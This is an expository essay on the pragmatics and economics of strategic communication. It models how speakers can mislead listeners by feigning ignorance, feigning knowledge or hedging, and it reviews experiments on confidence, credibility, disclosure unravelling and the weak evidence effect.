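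She can't get him much further with these words. Even if he is completely convinced that she tested only two machines, he ends at 0.53, slightly above where he began, because "some passed" is mildly good news. She could truthfully add that the first two passed, which would take him to 0.8, but that rise would come from the two good results. Her pretence only hides the bad one, leaving him with the belief he would have had if she had never tested the third machine.

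Now suppose all three machines failed, and she would rather not be the one to say so. "Some failed" is true, but it suggests that at least one works. It also leaves her open to blame, because she appears to know. To protect herself, she can say "Some failed, as far as I know". A listener can infer from such phrases how confident the speaker is. In *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021), Shiv tells Logan that a restaurant might be close, and Logan infers that she isn't confident, because otherwise she would have said that it was. The manager can treat "as far as I know" in the same way and lower *q*.

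An inspector who tested two machines says "Some failed" with probability 0.36, so the formula for this case is:

P(all failed | "some failed") = 0.008(1 − q) / (0.48q + 0.36(1 − q))

Without the hedge (*q* = 0.9), the manager gives total failure a probability of 0.2%. With it (*q* = 0.1), he gives it 1.9%, so he is still 98% sure that something works. When he finds three dead machines on Monday, the hedge lets her point out that she never claimed to know the full result.

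The hedge raises his belief in total failure so little only because total failure was so improbable. If the machines were old and each failed with probability 0.8, the figures would mirror those in the table, and the same five words would raise that belief from 0.10 to 0.51. So hedging for cover works best when the speaker is hiding something the listener would never have expected. When he already half expects the truth, removing the false reassurance restores most of his belief in it.

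Feigned knowledge can do more damage. Suppose she tested two machines, both passed, and she sells spare parts. On her own evidence, the chance that all three are sound is 0.8. If she tells the manager, "I've been over all three, and some passed", and he trusts her at *q* = 0.9, his belief that all are sound falls to 0.10. That is 70 points below what her evidence supports and 41 points below what he believed before she spoke. With complete trust, it falls to zero. Her only false claim is that she tested all three.

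An inspector who feigns ignorance withholds information from her customer, so his conclusion can't move much beyond what it would have been without that information. Feigned knowledge gives him a reason to draw a conclusion that nobody's evidence supports, and the only limit is how far he believes her. It also doesn't require her to have anything to hide, as feigned ignorance does.

### What a plain "some" gives away

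The last column of the table shows that hearing "Some passed" makes a manager less sure that the inspector tested everything. A manager who starts out 90% sure drops to 82%, and one who starts at 50% drops to 33%, because a partly informed inspector says "some" twice as often as a fully informed one.

Schwarz thinks that models like this get it backwards. If you had no view about how much someone knew, and she told you that some of the apples are red, you would conclude that she had probably seen them all. Similarly, "Al has hired two cooks" sounds as if the speaker knows how many Al hired. That seems right, and it fits the previous section's view that a plain statement presents the speaker as knowing.

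Schwarz's explanation starts from the alternative "at least two", which suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact number, as Cremers and colleagues found in most of their experiments. Informed speakers will avoid it so as not to seem ignorant, while uninformed speakers will prefer it. Plain "two" then comes mostly from informed speakers, and listeners can learn to interpret it that way. This assumes that speakers care whether they seem informed, but Schwarz also gets the effect without that assumption, by modelling a listener who is unsure how much the speaker values brevity. A speaker who says "at least two" is evidently not trying to be brief, so she would have said "exactly two" if she could. A speaker who says "two" may know the exact number and just be brief. After several rounds of speakers and listeners reasoning about each other, "two" becomes a sign of knowledge.

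*Assertion and Belief* (2026) gets a similar result more simply, with a small RSA model whose speaker can say "I don't know". A speaker with no view on a question has several true things to say and makes the bare statement only a quarter of the time, while a speaker who believes the statement always makes it. A listener who hears the bare statement therefore gives a probability of 0.67 to the statement being true and the speaker having a view, and 0.17 to it being true and the speaker having no view. The paper presents this model mainly for its faults, one of which is that its speaker would also say Moore's contradictory-sounding sentences.

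The same idea can be added to the machine example. Suppose that nine out of ten inspectors who tested only two machines add a hedge such as "as far as I know", and that inspectors who tested all three never do. The probability that a partly informed inspector says a plain "Some passed" then falls from 0.96 to 0.096. If a manager starts with a *q* of 0.5, hearing the plain sentence raises it to 0.83 instead of lowering it to 0.33, and his belief that all three machines are sound is 0.09 instead of 0.36. A plain "some" is a sign of knowledge whenever more than half of the partly informed inspectors hedge.

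An inspector who never opened the third of three machines can feign knowledge of it by leaving out the hedge that an honest colleague would have added. She needn't say that she has checked all three. The more reliably her colleagues hedge, the more she gains by leaving the hedge out.

### A speaker who only wants to inform

In all these equations, the speaker wants the listener to believe the truth. Schwarz says this of his juice model, which assumes that the speaker is well-informed and cooperative, then relaxes the first assumption. Goodman and Stuhlmüller assume that both parties know what access the speaker has to information, so she can't lie about it. In all the moves above, a dishonest inspector exploits a manager who interprets her as if she were honest. He reasons soundly but doesn't consider what she stands to gain.

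Modellers can give the speaker other goals. Scontras and colleagues describe a formula, developed for polite speech, in which she weighs informing the listener against pleasing him:

value of saying w = x · ln Literal(s | w) + (1 − x) · E[V(s)] − cost of w

Here V(s) is how much the listener would like the state *s* to be true, and the formula averages it over what he would believe after hearing *w*. The formula then describes a speaker who calls a friend's ugly haircut "an interesting look". If V were instead what the speaker earns when the listener believes *s*, the formula would describe the inspector who sells parts. A listener can use such a model to work out the speaker's goals from her words if he knows the truth, or the truth if he knows her goals, but the manager usually knows neither.

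In *Joint inference about pragmatically-relevant contextual features*, Cummins and Rohde think that listeners seldom know in advance how informed or cooperative a speaker is, and have to judge both partly from what she says. They propose treating the listener as unsure of the speaker's cooperativeness as well as her knowledge, and complain that most research assumes a fully cooperative speaker.

Real listeners do seem to consider how much a speaker knows. Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025), in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*, found that people drew more scalar implicatures in a card game when they believed a knowledgeable, cooperative partner was describing the cards than when the descriptions just appeared on the screen. They also cite work by Dulcinati in which people drew more implicatures from a partner in a game than from a competitor. The 41 points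 that the inspector gained by feigning ignorance depended on her claim lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.1. If the manager remembers who repaired the third machine last month, *q* may fall much less.

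## How far do listeners follow a speaker who sounds sure?

The inspector who claimed to have tested all three machines could mislead her manager only as far as he believed her. In the model, the modeller chooses a number for how much he believes her. In real conversations, listeners judge how much a speaker knows partly from how sure she sounds. Psychologists have measured how much credibility she gains by sounding sure and how much she loses if she turns out to be wrong.

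### "I know", "I believe" and the plain statement

A detective investigating an art heist hears a colleague say that the suspect, Emily Brown, was doing all right financially. The detective has just seen a bank statement that suggests otherwise. She can reply "The suspect was in need of money", or begin that sentence with "I know that" or "I believe that". *Epistemicity and communicative strategies* tested 86 people in the detective's role. Each briefed a colleague about one suspect and interrogated another, using both strong evidence (such as the bank statement) and weak evidence (such as a friend's remark about money). Afterwards they rated how certain each piece of evidence made them, from 0 to 100.

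Participants rated the evidence as more convincing when they chose "I know" (86 on average) than when they chose the plain statement (80) or "I believe" (67). They also adjusted to the listener, even though they found the evidence equally convincing in both scenes. They said "I know" 123 times to the colleague and 205 times to the suspect, and "I believe" 425 times to the colleague and 310 times to the suspect.

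Even people who were almost certain tended to give their colleague the plain statement. At a rating near 100, the researchers' statistical model estimates the chance of choosing "I know" over the plain statement at 0.40 in the briefing and 0.64 in the interrogation. They suggest that "I know that she needed money" treats her need as already settled between the two people talking, which is high-handed towards a colleague who has just said the opposite. The plain statement makes the same claim but leaves him room to dispute it. The difference between the two scenes was reliable, but the researchers describe their support for this explanation as weak.

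Another 121 people then watched a detective use the three phrases and rated how certain he was. "I know" scored 80, the plain statement 73 and "I believe" 56, the same order the speakers had given. The ratings didn't reliably differ between the detective talking to a colleague and talking to a suspect, so the hearers didn't allow for an interrogator's reasons to sound surer than he is. They were only bystanders, and a suspect under questioning would presumably be warier. People do sometimes correct for a speaker's motives. *Epistemicity and communicative strategies* cites work by Bonnefon and Villejoubert in which people judged severe outcomes to be more likely than the speaker's words conveyed, apparently because they expected the speaker to be tactful.

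The seven-point gap between "I know" and the plain statement fits poorly with van Elswyk's view that a plain statement signals knowledge. It fits better with Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), who argue in *Assertion is Weak* that people may properly assert whatever they believe, and that belief doesn't require much certainty. In one of their examples, Liam says that John will bring Indian food to dinner, and this sounds fine even if Liam is only 55% confident. Despite the gap, a speaker who wants to seem informed gains a good deal by leaving out the hedge, since the plain statement scored 17 points above "I believe".

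### The same remark from somebody who knows the place

The experiment with Laura's letters showed that listeners infer less from "some" when the speaker is only partly informed. Bergen and Grodner found the same in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (2012), where the speakers had either skimmed a document or read it carefully.

*Why are you telling me this?* extends the finding to remarks that contain no word like "some". A girl called Suzy tells her father about her day, with remarks like "I saw that the library walls are blue." In one half of the experiment she has gone back to her own school after the summer holidays, and in the other she has been on a trip to the Prime Minister's office. After each remark, participants answered whether things had been the same or different a few months earlier. Suzy never says that anything has changed, but a listener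 can infer it by asking why she would mention the colour of a wall. That inference only makes sense if she knew what the wall looked like before.

In the first experiment, with 203 people, participants answered "different" more often about the school than about the Prime Minister's office. Opening with "Hey, guess what" did not reliably increase the effect. The second experiment, with 205 people, found the same difference between the places, and participants answered "different" more often when the researchers described Suzy as quiet and not very chatty. Two further experiments repeated the effect of knowledge. Participants sometimes answered "different" about the Prime Minister's office too, especially when Suzy was quiet, though she could hardly have known what it used to look like. The researchers suspect that these people thought she must be hinting at something and had no other way to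 express this in their answers.

An inspector can mislead without making any claim about a test. If she remarks that the third machine has a steel belt, a manager who takes her for a regular visitor may conclude that somebody recently replaced the belt. If he takes her for a stranger, he would hear only a description. The experiments establish that listeners' conclusions depend on what they have been told the speaker knows, because the researchers told participants which place Suzy knew. They didn't test whether Suzy could have created the same impression by acting as if she knew it.

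### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, tested how a confident speaker's credibility changes as listeners learn more. Their 108 participants read two witnesses' statements about a car accident. The witnesses disagreed about which driver was at fault but identified the same man as a passenger. One sounded sure of everything, and the other was sure about the accident and the weather but not about the man. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement they believed. They repeated both judgments after learning that both witnesses had identified the wrong man, and again after learning that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver.

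In a second experiment, 109 people read the same statements but learned that the identification was right. They then learned from camera footage that the passenger's back had been turned, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Hedging witness | Believed the confident witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
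| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| The passenger had an identical twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| Experiment 2: only the statements | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

Before anyone checked the testimony, participants rated the confident witness about half a point above the hedging one, a real but modest advantage. When both turned out to have made the same mistake, the confident witness's rating fell by 1.7 points and the hedging witness's rose by 0.3.

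In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues report three experiments in which participants received identical advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one. Participants were more likely to follow the confident sender, but when the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident sender more.

### Why confidence persuades

On one account, confidence persuades because it is evidence of knowledge. People are usually surer when they know more, so a listener who defers to the surer person usually defers to the better informed one. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether knowledge leads to confidence and confidence to persuasion. They gave pairs of students the same nine photographs and asked them to identify a suspect. One student in each pair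 had a composite picture that closely resembled one of the faces, and the other had a poor one. They could talk for two minutes but could not see each other's composite. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one and nothing if they disagreed.

Students with the good picture were more confident in their answers (70 out of 100, against 57) and persuaded their partner on 61% of trials, against 32% for students with the poor picture. In a pilot study, people who had only the poor picture found the right face 7% of the time when they worked alone and 60% of the time after talking to a better informed partner. Some of that improvement must have come from the details partners shared, since they compared ears, eyebrows and even an earring. In a second experiment, students matched the sizes of geometric shapes, which gave them less to describe, and the gap in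 persuasion grew to 86% against 8%. In a third, the effect was about as strong by instant message as face to face, so it doesn't require a confident voice or posture.

On the other account, a confident speaker commits herself to accepting a loss, usually of reputation, if what she said proves unreliable, and this gives the listener a reason to accept it. Vullioud and colleagues tested the prediction that a speaker whose message was accepted because of her confidence should lose more when it fails than one whose message was accepted for some other reason. Participants chose between two advisers who differed in either confidence or competence, and followed the more confident or the more competent one. When the advice failed, the adviser chosen for confidence lost more trust than the one chosen for competence.

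That result favours commitment, though not conclusively. A listener who has reasons besides an adviser's confidence to think her competent can put one mistake down to bad luck. If her confidence was his only reason for trusting her, the mistake removes it.

The students in the photograph experiment fit the evidence account better. They learned their earnings only after the last trial, so they couldn't find out that a partner's confident answer was wrong and hold it against him in the next round. The lucky witness is also hard to explain if commitment only means answering for the truth of what you say. He identified the right man, but still lost more than a point when participants learned that he couldn't have seen the face. Pozzi and Mazzarella address this with the philosopher Katherine Hawley's idea that a trustworthy person doesn't take on commitments she may be unable to keep. On that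 version, a speaker also answers for having had good evidence, which makes the two accounts nearly the same.

The twin case still shows a trace of commitment. The confident witness had an excellent excuse, but his rating recovered only to 4.07, slightly below his initial 4.38. The earlier study that Pozzi and Mazzarella were replicating found a full recovery, so the remaining gap may not be robust. Evidence alone explains most of these results, but commitment is needed to explain why confidence still counts as evidence when anybody can fake it.

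### When sounding sure is cheap

If the threat of a penalty keeps confident speakers honest, their confidence should be least reliable where a penalty is unlikely, most obviously when the listener can't check the claim. The parts seller who falsely says "I've been over all three" won't be caught if the manager scraps the third machine before anybody opens it.

The ratings in the table give a rough idea of how often listeners must check claims before sounding sure stops helping a speaker. Averaged over the two experiments, the confident witness led the hedging one by 0.49 points before any check. He led by 0.69 after a check proved him right and trailed by 1.43 after one proved him wrong. If listeners always check, a speaker has to be right about two times in three to gain from sounding sure. A speaker who is always wrong still gains on average until listeners check about one claim in four.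 These are ratings of a fictional witness, and real losses may be larger or smaller, but sounding sure helps an overconfident speaker wherever checks are rare.

A speaker can also show confidence without stating it, which makes it hard to check. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) had 444 people choose a partner for a task of reading emotions from photographs of faces, with a prize draw at stake. Half of them read what two candidates had said about their practice round: one was confident that he had beaten the vast majority, and the other thought he was probably below average. The other half watched videos in which the candidates talked only about things like where they came from. One sprawled with his arms across the neighbouring chairs, and the other hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. In both groups, almost 70% chose the confident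 man.

Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Of those who had read the statements, 60% now preferred the cautious man, but 67% of those who had seen the videos still chose the confident one, who hadn't said anything that the score could disprove. When Tenney and colleagues had both candidates claim that they had never been confident about the task, participants found this more believable from the man who had only looked confident (3.6 out of 6) than from the man who had said he was (2.3).

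To check that deniability was the reason, researchers showed 536 people the same videos of two men who introduced themselves and then tapped at a tablet, one briskly and one hesitantly. Half the viewers believed that the men were doing the practice round, and half that they were rating products online. After the poor scores came out, 47% of the first group and 63% of the second chose the brisk man. The second group had evidently not seen his manner as irrelevant to the task from the start, since 77% of them had chosen him before they knew the scores.

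The prospect of never meeting again should have a similar effect, because a speaker loses little by damaging her reputation if nobody she deals with later will hear of it. The listener's suspicion can make up for this missing penalty. Pulford and colleagues limit their account to people with shared interests, and give the example of a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car is good for another five years. They expect the customer to be unmoved, because he can see that their interests differ.

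Rivalry, by contrast, can push speakers to sound surer. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes an "arms race" in which politicians have reason to display more confidence than their rivals do. Speakers under this kind of pressure may also come to feel the confidence they display. In the experiment reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2017), people did a demanding mental task, and half of them were told that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people became privately more confident of their own performance than the rest. Their confidence was unjustified but sincere, so a listener looking for a lie might not find one.

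### Do listeners dislike people who hedge?

Listeners may simply find hedgers unappealing, without reasoning about their knowledge or commitment. If so, strategic hedging would work poorly, because a speaker who hedged to avoid liability would also lose her audience. Research cited in *Epistemicity and communicative strategies* does find that people see hedgers as less authoritative, though also as warmer.

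Listeners seem to mark down a person who appears unsure of himself but to be fairly tolerant of doubt about a particular claim. Pozzi and Mazzarella's hedging witness was unsure about the man's identity but firm about the rest, and his credibility stayed between 3.8 and 4.1 through all six ratings. Tenney and colleagues' cautious candidates doubted their own ability or looked timid altogether, and participants initially rated them more than a point below the confident candidates as partners. The timid-looking man stayed behind even after his rival had done equally badly. The man who had only said that he expected a poor score kept his initial rating of 3.19 and overtook his rival, who fell to 2.80. The comparison between the two studies is loose because their tasks differ.

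Participants also didn't hold it against the hedging witness when the man he had been unsure about turned out to be the right one. His rating was 4.03 before they knew and 4.10 afterwards, while his confident rival's rose from 4.42 to 4.79. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that participants didn't see his underconfidence as insincere or uncooperative. That would help a witness who knows the answer but doesn't want to commit to it. However, nothing in the story gave participants a reason to think that this witness knew more than he admitted.

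## Can a false claim of ignorance survive a suspicious listener?

So far, the manager has taken the inspector's feigned ignorance ("I couldn't tell you about the third") at face value. A manager who remembers that she repaired the third machine last month will be warier, because he knows she might say this either because she never tested the machine or because she watched it fail. How much the claim still helps her depends on how often an inspector in her position really wouldn't know.

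Economists worked out most of the theory, using sellers and company managers as the speakers instead of inspectors. They assume that a speaker can hold back evidence but can't forge it. In their models, saying "I don't know" is equivalent to staying silent, because anyone can claim ignorance without being able to prove it.

### When everybody knows that the speaker knows

Suppose a seller knows what her goods are worth. The value lies between 0 and 1, and the buyer initially considers every value equally likely. She can show him a certificate that proves the value, or withhold it. He pays whatever he expects the goods to be worth.

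If every seller kept quiet, the buyer would pay 1/2. But any seller whose goods were worth more than that would show her certificate to get a better price. Knowing this, the buyer would conclude that a silent seller's goods are worth between 0 and 1/2, and offer her 1/4. Sellers with goods worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then do better by showing their certificates, so the offer to silent sellers would fall to 1/8, and so on. In the end the offer falls to zero, and every seller except perhaps the one with the worst goods shows her certificate.

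In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who earns a commission and holds several pieces of data about his product. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable data. The salesman's best reply is to reveal everything. Economists call this result unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

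The process can't stop halfway. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the average of everything below a cutoff is always lower than the cutoff, so the person at the cutoff always prefers to disclose. In his example, students' grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal theirs, an employer will expect 2.9 from the rest, so a student with 3.5 will reveal theirs too.

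The worst case for an inspector who wants to feign ignorance is a manager who is certain that she tested the third machine, because the manager will take "I couldn't tell you" as a confession. Every speaker is in this position about some facts, as Bronson was about his bank accounts. Marty, Degano and Romoli (2026) point out in *Spreading ignorance* that "I have five children, or Tom does" sounds wrong in ordinary conversation unless the speaker has something like severe amnesia.

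Milgrom's result requires that telling costs nothing and that the listener can detect any withholding. Suppose showing the certificate costs the seller an amount *c*. She will show it only if the value minus *c* exceeds the price she would get by staying silent. If sellers below some value T keep quiet, that price is T/2, so the seller at the cutoff has T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps everyone below 0.2 silent. Smith traces this version to work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in the early 1980s. An open refusal therefore needn't be damning either, if the listener knows of an innocent reason for it.

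People also seem to be less sceptical than the theory requires. In a simple laboratory game in Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what the senders had left out, unless they got repeated feedback. How much the senders withheld varied with what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

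### When she might really not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer drops Milgrom's other condition, that the listener can detect withholding. In the model as Smith presents it, the manager has no information with probability *p*, and she can't prove that she has none. A manager with bad news can then pass for one who has no news.

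The seller with the certificate shows how far this goes. Let T again be the value below which an informed seller keeps quiet. The buyer faces two kinds of silent seller:

- uninformed ones, with probability p, whose goods are worth 1/2 on average
- informed ones who are hiding a value below T, with probability (1 − p)T, whose goods are worth T/2 on average

He can't tell them apart, so he offers them all the average:

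Price of silence = [p · 1/2 + (1 − p)T · T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

An informed seller whose goods are worth exactly T must be indifferent between showing the certificate and keeping quiet, so the price of silence equals T. Putting T on the left and multiplying out gives:

(1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0

The positive solution is:

T = (√p − p) / (1 − p) = √p / (1 + √p)

If a quarter of sellers are uninformed, T is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. These sellers are silent because they know nothing, and their goods average 1/2. A third of the informed sellers, who make up another quarter of the total, are silent because they are hiding something, and their goods average 1/6. The two groups together average 1/3, which equals T and is the price the buyer offers.

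If only one seller in a hundred is uninformed, T falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The share of sellers who keep quiet is √p, and so is the share of quiet sellers who are honestly ignorant. So in this market one seller in ten pleads ignorance, and nine out of ten of those pleas are false. The buyer knows this, yet the sellers who feign ignorance still get a price of 0.09 for goods worth 0.045 on average. The claim has lost most of its value, and it loses the rest only when *p* reaches zero and unravelling takes over.

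These results hold even when the buyer is suspicious. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium price for a silent seller's goods is the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could justify, so the buyer is already as suspicious as he can reasonably be. He pays the right price on average, so the loss falls on the honestly ignorant sellers. When *p* is 1/4, they get 1/3 for goods worth 1/2 on average, and their loss exactly equals the hiders' gain.

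Smith proves that the threshold is unique, that it always lies below the average value, and that it rises with *p*. If values follow a bell curve, how often sellers disclose doesn't depend on the average or the spread. So sellers in a market with better goods would hide information just as often, as long as ignorance was equally common.

The model includes no penalty for hiding information, which makes it too pessimistic about disclosure, at least by managers. Smith notes that firms disclose bad news more often than models of this kind can explain. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late.

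### The machines again

The manager in the workshop can reason like the buyer. Suppose that half the inspectors test only two machines and half test all three, and that each machine passes with probability 0.8. Inspectors who know that all three passed say so. Among those who know that some passed and some failed, a share *f* claim to have seen only two machines, and the rest admit the failure. The manager knows all this when his inspector says, "Some passed, but I only got to two of them."

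An inspector who really tested two can say this whenever at least one of them passed. That accounts for 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 of all visits, and in 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256 of all visits she says it and the three machines are sound. The liars add 0.5 × 0.48 × f = 0.24f, and in their case the three are never all sound. So:

P(all passed | she claims to have seen two) = 0.256 / (0.48 + 0.24f)

The table also gives the figures for a workshop where only one inspector in ten stops at two machines.

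| Share of informed inspectors with a failure to hide who feign ignorance | Claims that are false (half of inspectors uninformed) | Belief that all passed (half uninformed) | Belief that all passed (one in ten uninformed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Half | 20% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| All | 33% | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The first row is for the trusting manager from the earlier calculation. Each later figure is 0.53 multiplied by the chance that the claim is honest.

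The bottom row matches the earlier figures for a plain "Some passed". Once every inspector with something to hide adds "but I only got to two", everyone who would have said "some" adds those words. The manager then learns nothing from them and has to rely on his general view of how often inspectors finish the job.

If an inspector admits a failure, the manager's belief that all three are sound falls to zero. If nobody feigned ignorance, a claim of ignorance would leave that belief at 0.53, so an inspector who cared only about the manager's belief would feign ignorance. Smith makes the same argument about a manager whose news can be bad, middling or good. Full disclosure can't be an equilibrium, because investors would then take silence for honest ignorance, and the manager with bad news would keep quiet. Among inspectors, the lie therefore spreads until everyone with a failure to hide tells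 it, and even then it leaves the manager's belief at 0.36. Only something outside this calculation, such as conscience or the risk of exposure, could keep the share of liars lower.

An inspector can try to sound more credible by being specific: "The first two passed, but I never got to the third." A trusting manager would put the probability that the third machine works at 0.8. But suppose half of inspectors are uninformed and every informed inspector who can use this lie does. If inspectors can test any two machines they like, a liar who found a single failure can always claim that machine is the one she missed, and the manager's estimate falls to 0.50. If the firm makes everyone test the machines in the same order, she can tell this story only when the third machine is the single failure, and his estimate is 0.67. The fixed order helps him even if he checks no individual claim. Under either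 rule, he still believes an honest inspector less than he should, since her report warrants 0.8.

### Which excuses do listeners accept?

In the calculations, whether a false claim of ignorance survives depends mainly on how many other people honestly don't know. Smith's business examples show how much that number varies. Dye's model fits clinical trials because investors can't predict when a drug company will get the results, so they can't tell whether it has them yet. The model fits earnings forecasts badly because a firm almost certainly has some useful information about its own earnings.

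Ordinary listeners don't know the value of *p*, so they have to guess why a speaker said less than she could have. Fairchild, Mathis and Papafragou studied these guesses in *Pragmatics and social meaning*, with 126 English speakers in the United States. All of them saw a picture of the same young woman. Half read that she was Emma, from Boston with a strong Boston accent, and half that she was Yuqi, from China with a strong Chinese accent. In the story, a friend asks her for a snack. She looks in a refrigerator that holds bananas, apples and pears, and says, "There are bananas and apples." Participants wrote down why they thought she hadn't mentioned the pears.

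| Explanation for the missing pears | Emma | Yuqi |
|---|---|---|
| She couldn't: she lacked the word | 8% | 41% |
| She couldn't: she missed, mistook or forgot them | 32% | 35% |
| She wouldn't: she wanted to mislead her friend | 27% | 13% |
| She wouldn't: politeness, embarrassment or something else | 33% | 11% |

In total, 60% of participants thought Emma was unwilling to say more, compared with 24% for Yuqi. Participants were hardly more likely to think that Yuqi had overlooked the pears than that Emma had. Yuqi had one extra innocent explanation, which took the place of the guilty ones. Half as many participants suspected her of keeping the pears for herself as suspected Emma.

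A second experiment, with 200 people, tested an excuse unrelated to language. An inventor demonstrates a gadget for cutting noodles but doesn't mention that it attaches only to a wooden table. Participants chose between two reasons: she forgot because she has so many inventions, or she didn't want people to know. When the inventor was Yuqi, a non-native speaker, 71% chose forgetting, compared with 48% when she was Emma, a native speaker. Fairchild and colleagues suspect that listeners see any lapse by a non-native speaker as less deliberate. If so, saying "I forgot" would help a non-native speaker who was hiding the gadget's limits more than it would help a native speaker doing the same.

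The excuse also protected the speaker afterwards. In a third experiment, an inventor who had mentioned only one of the gadget's three features was about to show a new gadget, and 400 people chose whether to learn about it from her or from a stranger. They rated Yuqi and Emma equally unhelpful, but 57% went back to Yuqi and 30% to Emma. The stranger shared the inventor's background, which might have made switching away from Yuqi seem pointless. So in a fourth experiment Fairchild and colleagues dropped the stranger and asked 457 people how likely they would be to visit the same inventor's display again. The gap narrowed but remained, at 2.34 out of 5 for Yuqi and 1.84 for Emma.

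Neither woman claimed ignorance, so participants were making excuses for them. Emma could see the refrigerator, yet 40% of participants still found an innocent explanation for her, which is far from extreme scepticism. An inspector who wants to feign ignorance would do well to choose an excuse her listener would have thought of himself.

### Saying something weak when she could have said something strong

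A speaker with a poor case may offer a small piece of favourable evidence instead of pleading ignorance. With a suspicious listener, this can be worse than saying nothing. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may become less inclined to convict, because they expect a prosecutor who had a better witness to call them. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

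Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it with an RSA model much like the one for polite speech, except that the speaker's second goal is to persuade. With *s\** for what she wants the listener to believe:

value of saying w = ln Literal(s | w) + β · ln Literal(s\* | w)

When β is zero, the speaker only wants to inform. As β grows, she increasingly favours whatever supports her case, and a listener who knows this can discount what she says.

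They tested the model with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, and a judge can't. One contestant wins if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if he decides they average less. Each contestant may show him one stick. Everybody knows the rules, so the judge knows the contestants have seen every stick.

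Suppose the "longer" contestant shows a six-inch stick. Taken literally, this is mild evidence for her side. But if she always shows her longest stick, none of the other four is longer than six inches. If all lengths are equally likely, those four average about 3.5 inches and the whole set about 4. Even a seven-inch stick would count against her, because the expected average would be 4.6.

The 723 participants first looked at an example set and said which stick each contestant would show, then acted as judge. The 485 who had expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick moved against a contestant who showed a weak one, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 stayed at 50.1. Participants' own answers determined their group, so some other difference between the groups, such as attention, could explain the contrast, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge. The contrast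 is still better evidence for their account than the comparison of models. Their model fitted best, but its lead over one with no reasoning about the speaker's motives was small relative to the margins of error.

Nobody in the Stick Contest can plead ignorance, which is why weak evidence is so damaging there. Barnett and colleagues mention a related model of faint praise, in which a reference that says only "James has very good handwriting" counts against James if the writer ought to know more about him, but not if the writer barely knows him. Similarly, when the inspector says "Some passed" to a manager who thinks she tested everything, her remark counts against his machines. She can add "as far as I know" to present herself as someone who knows little about them.

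A listener's suspicion can also change what a clever speaker shows. If the listener doesn't know whether the speaker has an agenda, showing her best evidence may reveal that she does, so she may hold it back to look neutral. Some of the participants who expected weaker sticks may have reasoned this way.

### When withholding is part of the game

Dye's listener wonders whether the speaker knows. In some situations, the listener is sure that the speaker knows and won't tell, and nobody objects. In Grice's example, the organiser of a treasure hunt says that the prize is either in the garden or in the attic, and the children still assume that he knows where he put it.

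Fox (2014), in *Cancelling the Maxim of Quantity*, turned this into a puzzle for the standard Gricean account of implicature. In his game show, five of a hundred boxes hold a million dollars each. The host knows which five, and gives a hint: "There is money in box 20 or 25." Contestants don't infer that she is unsure which of the two it is. Yet Fox thinks they still infer that the money isn't in both, and could fairly complain if it was, but not if she had said "20 or 25 or both". On the Gricean account, both inferences depend on the assumption that the speaker says as much as she can. If that assumption is gone, contestants should draw neither.

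Marty, Romoli and colleagues, in *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, tested Fox's judgement with 202 people. Participants learned that the host had given the hint and that the previous contestant had opened box 20 and won. They then decided whether to try box 25 or any other box. After plain "or", 74% avoided box 25, compared with 36% after "or both". Participants might have avoided it because they expect game shows not to give money away twice. Another version therefore replaced the money with slime released over celebrities, which such shows are known for pouring freely. The previous contestant had opened box 20 and been slimed. After plain "or", 74% treated box 25 as safe, compared with 24% after "or both".

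The instructions stated that the host knew the answer, so the experiment assumed that listeners would not infer ignorance. It measured whether they still inferred "not both". Fox attributes this meaning to grammar, through a silent element in the sentence that works roughly like "only". On this account, the inference doesn't depend on the speaker's willingness to cooperate.

Marty and colleagues prefer to repair the Gricean account by splitting one assumption in two. On their version, a listener who hears "some" concludes only that the speaker isn't *in a position to communicate* "all", which can happen for two reasons. With K(all) as before, and W(all) for "she is willing to say that all passed", he starts from:

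¬[K(all) ∧ W(all)], which is the same as ¬K(all) ∨ ¬W(all)

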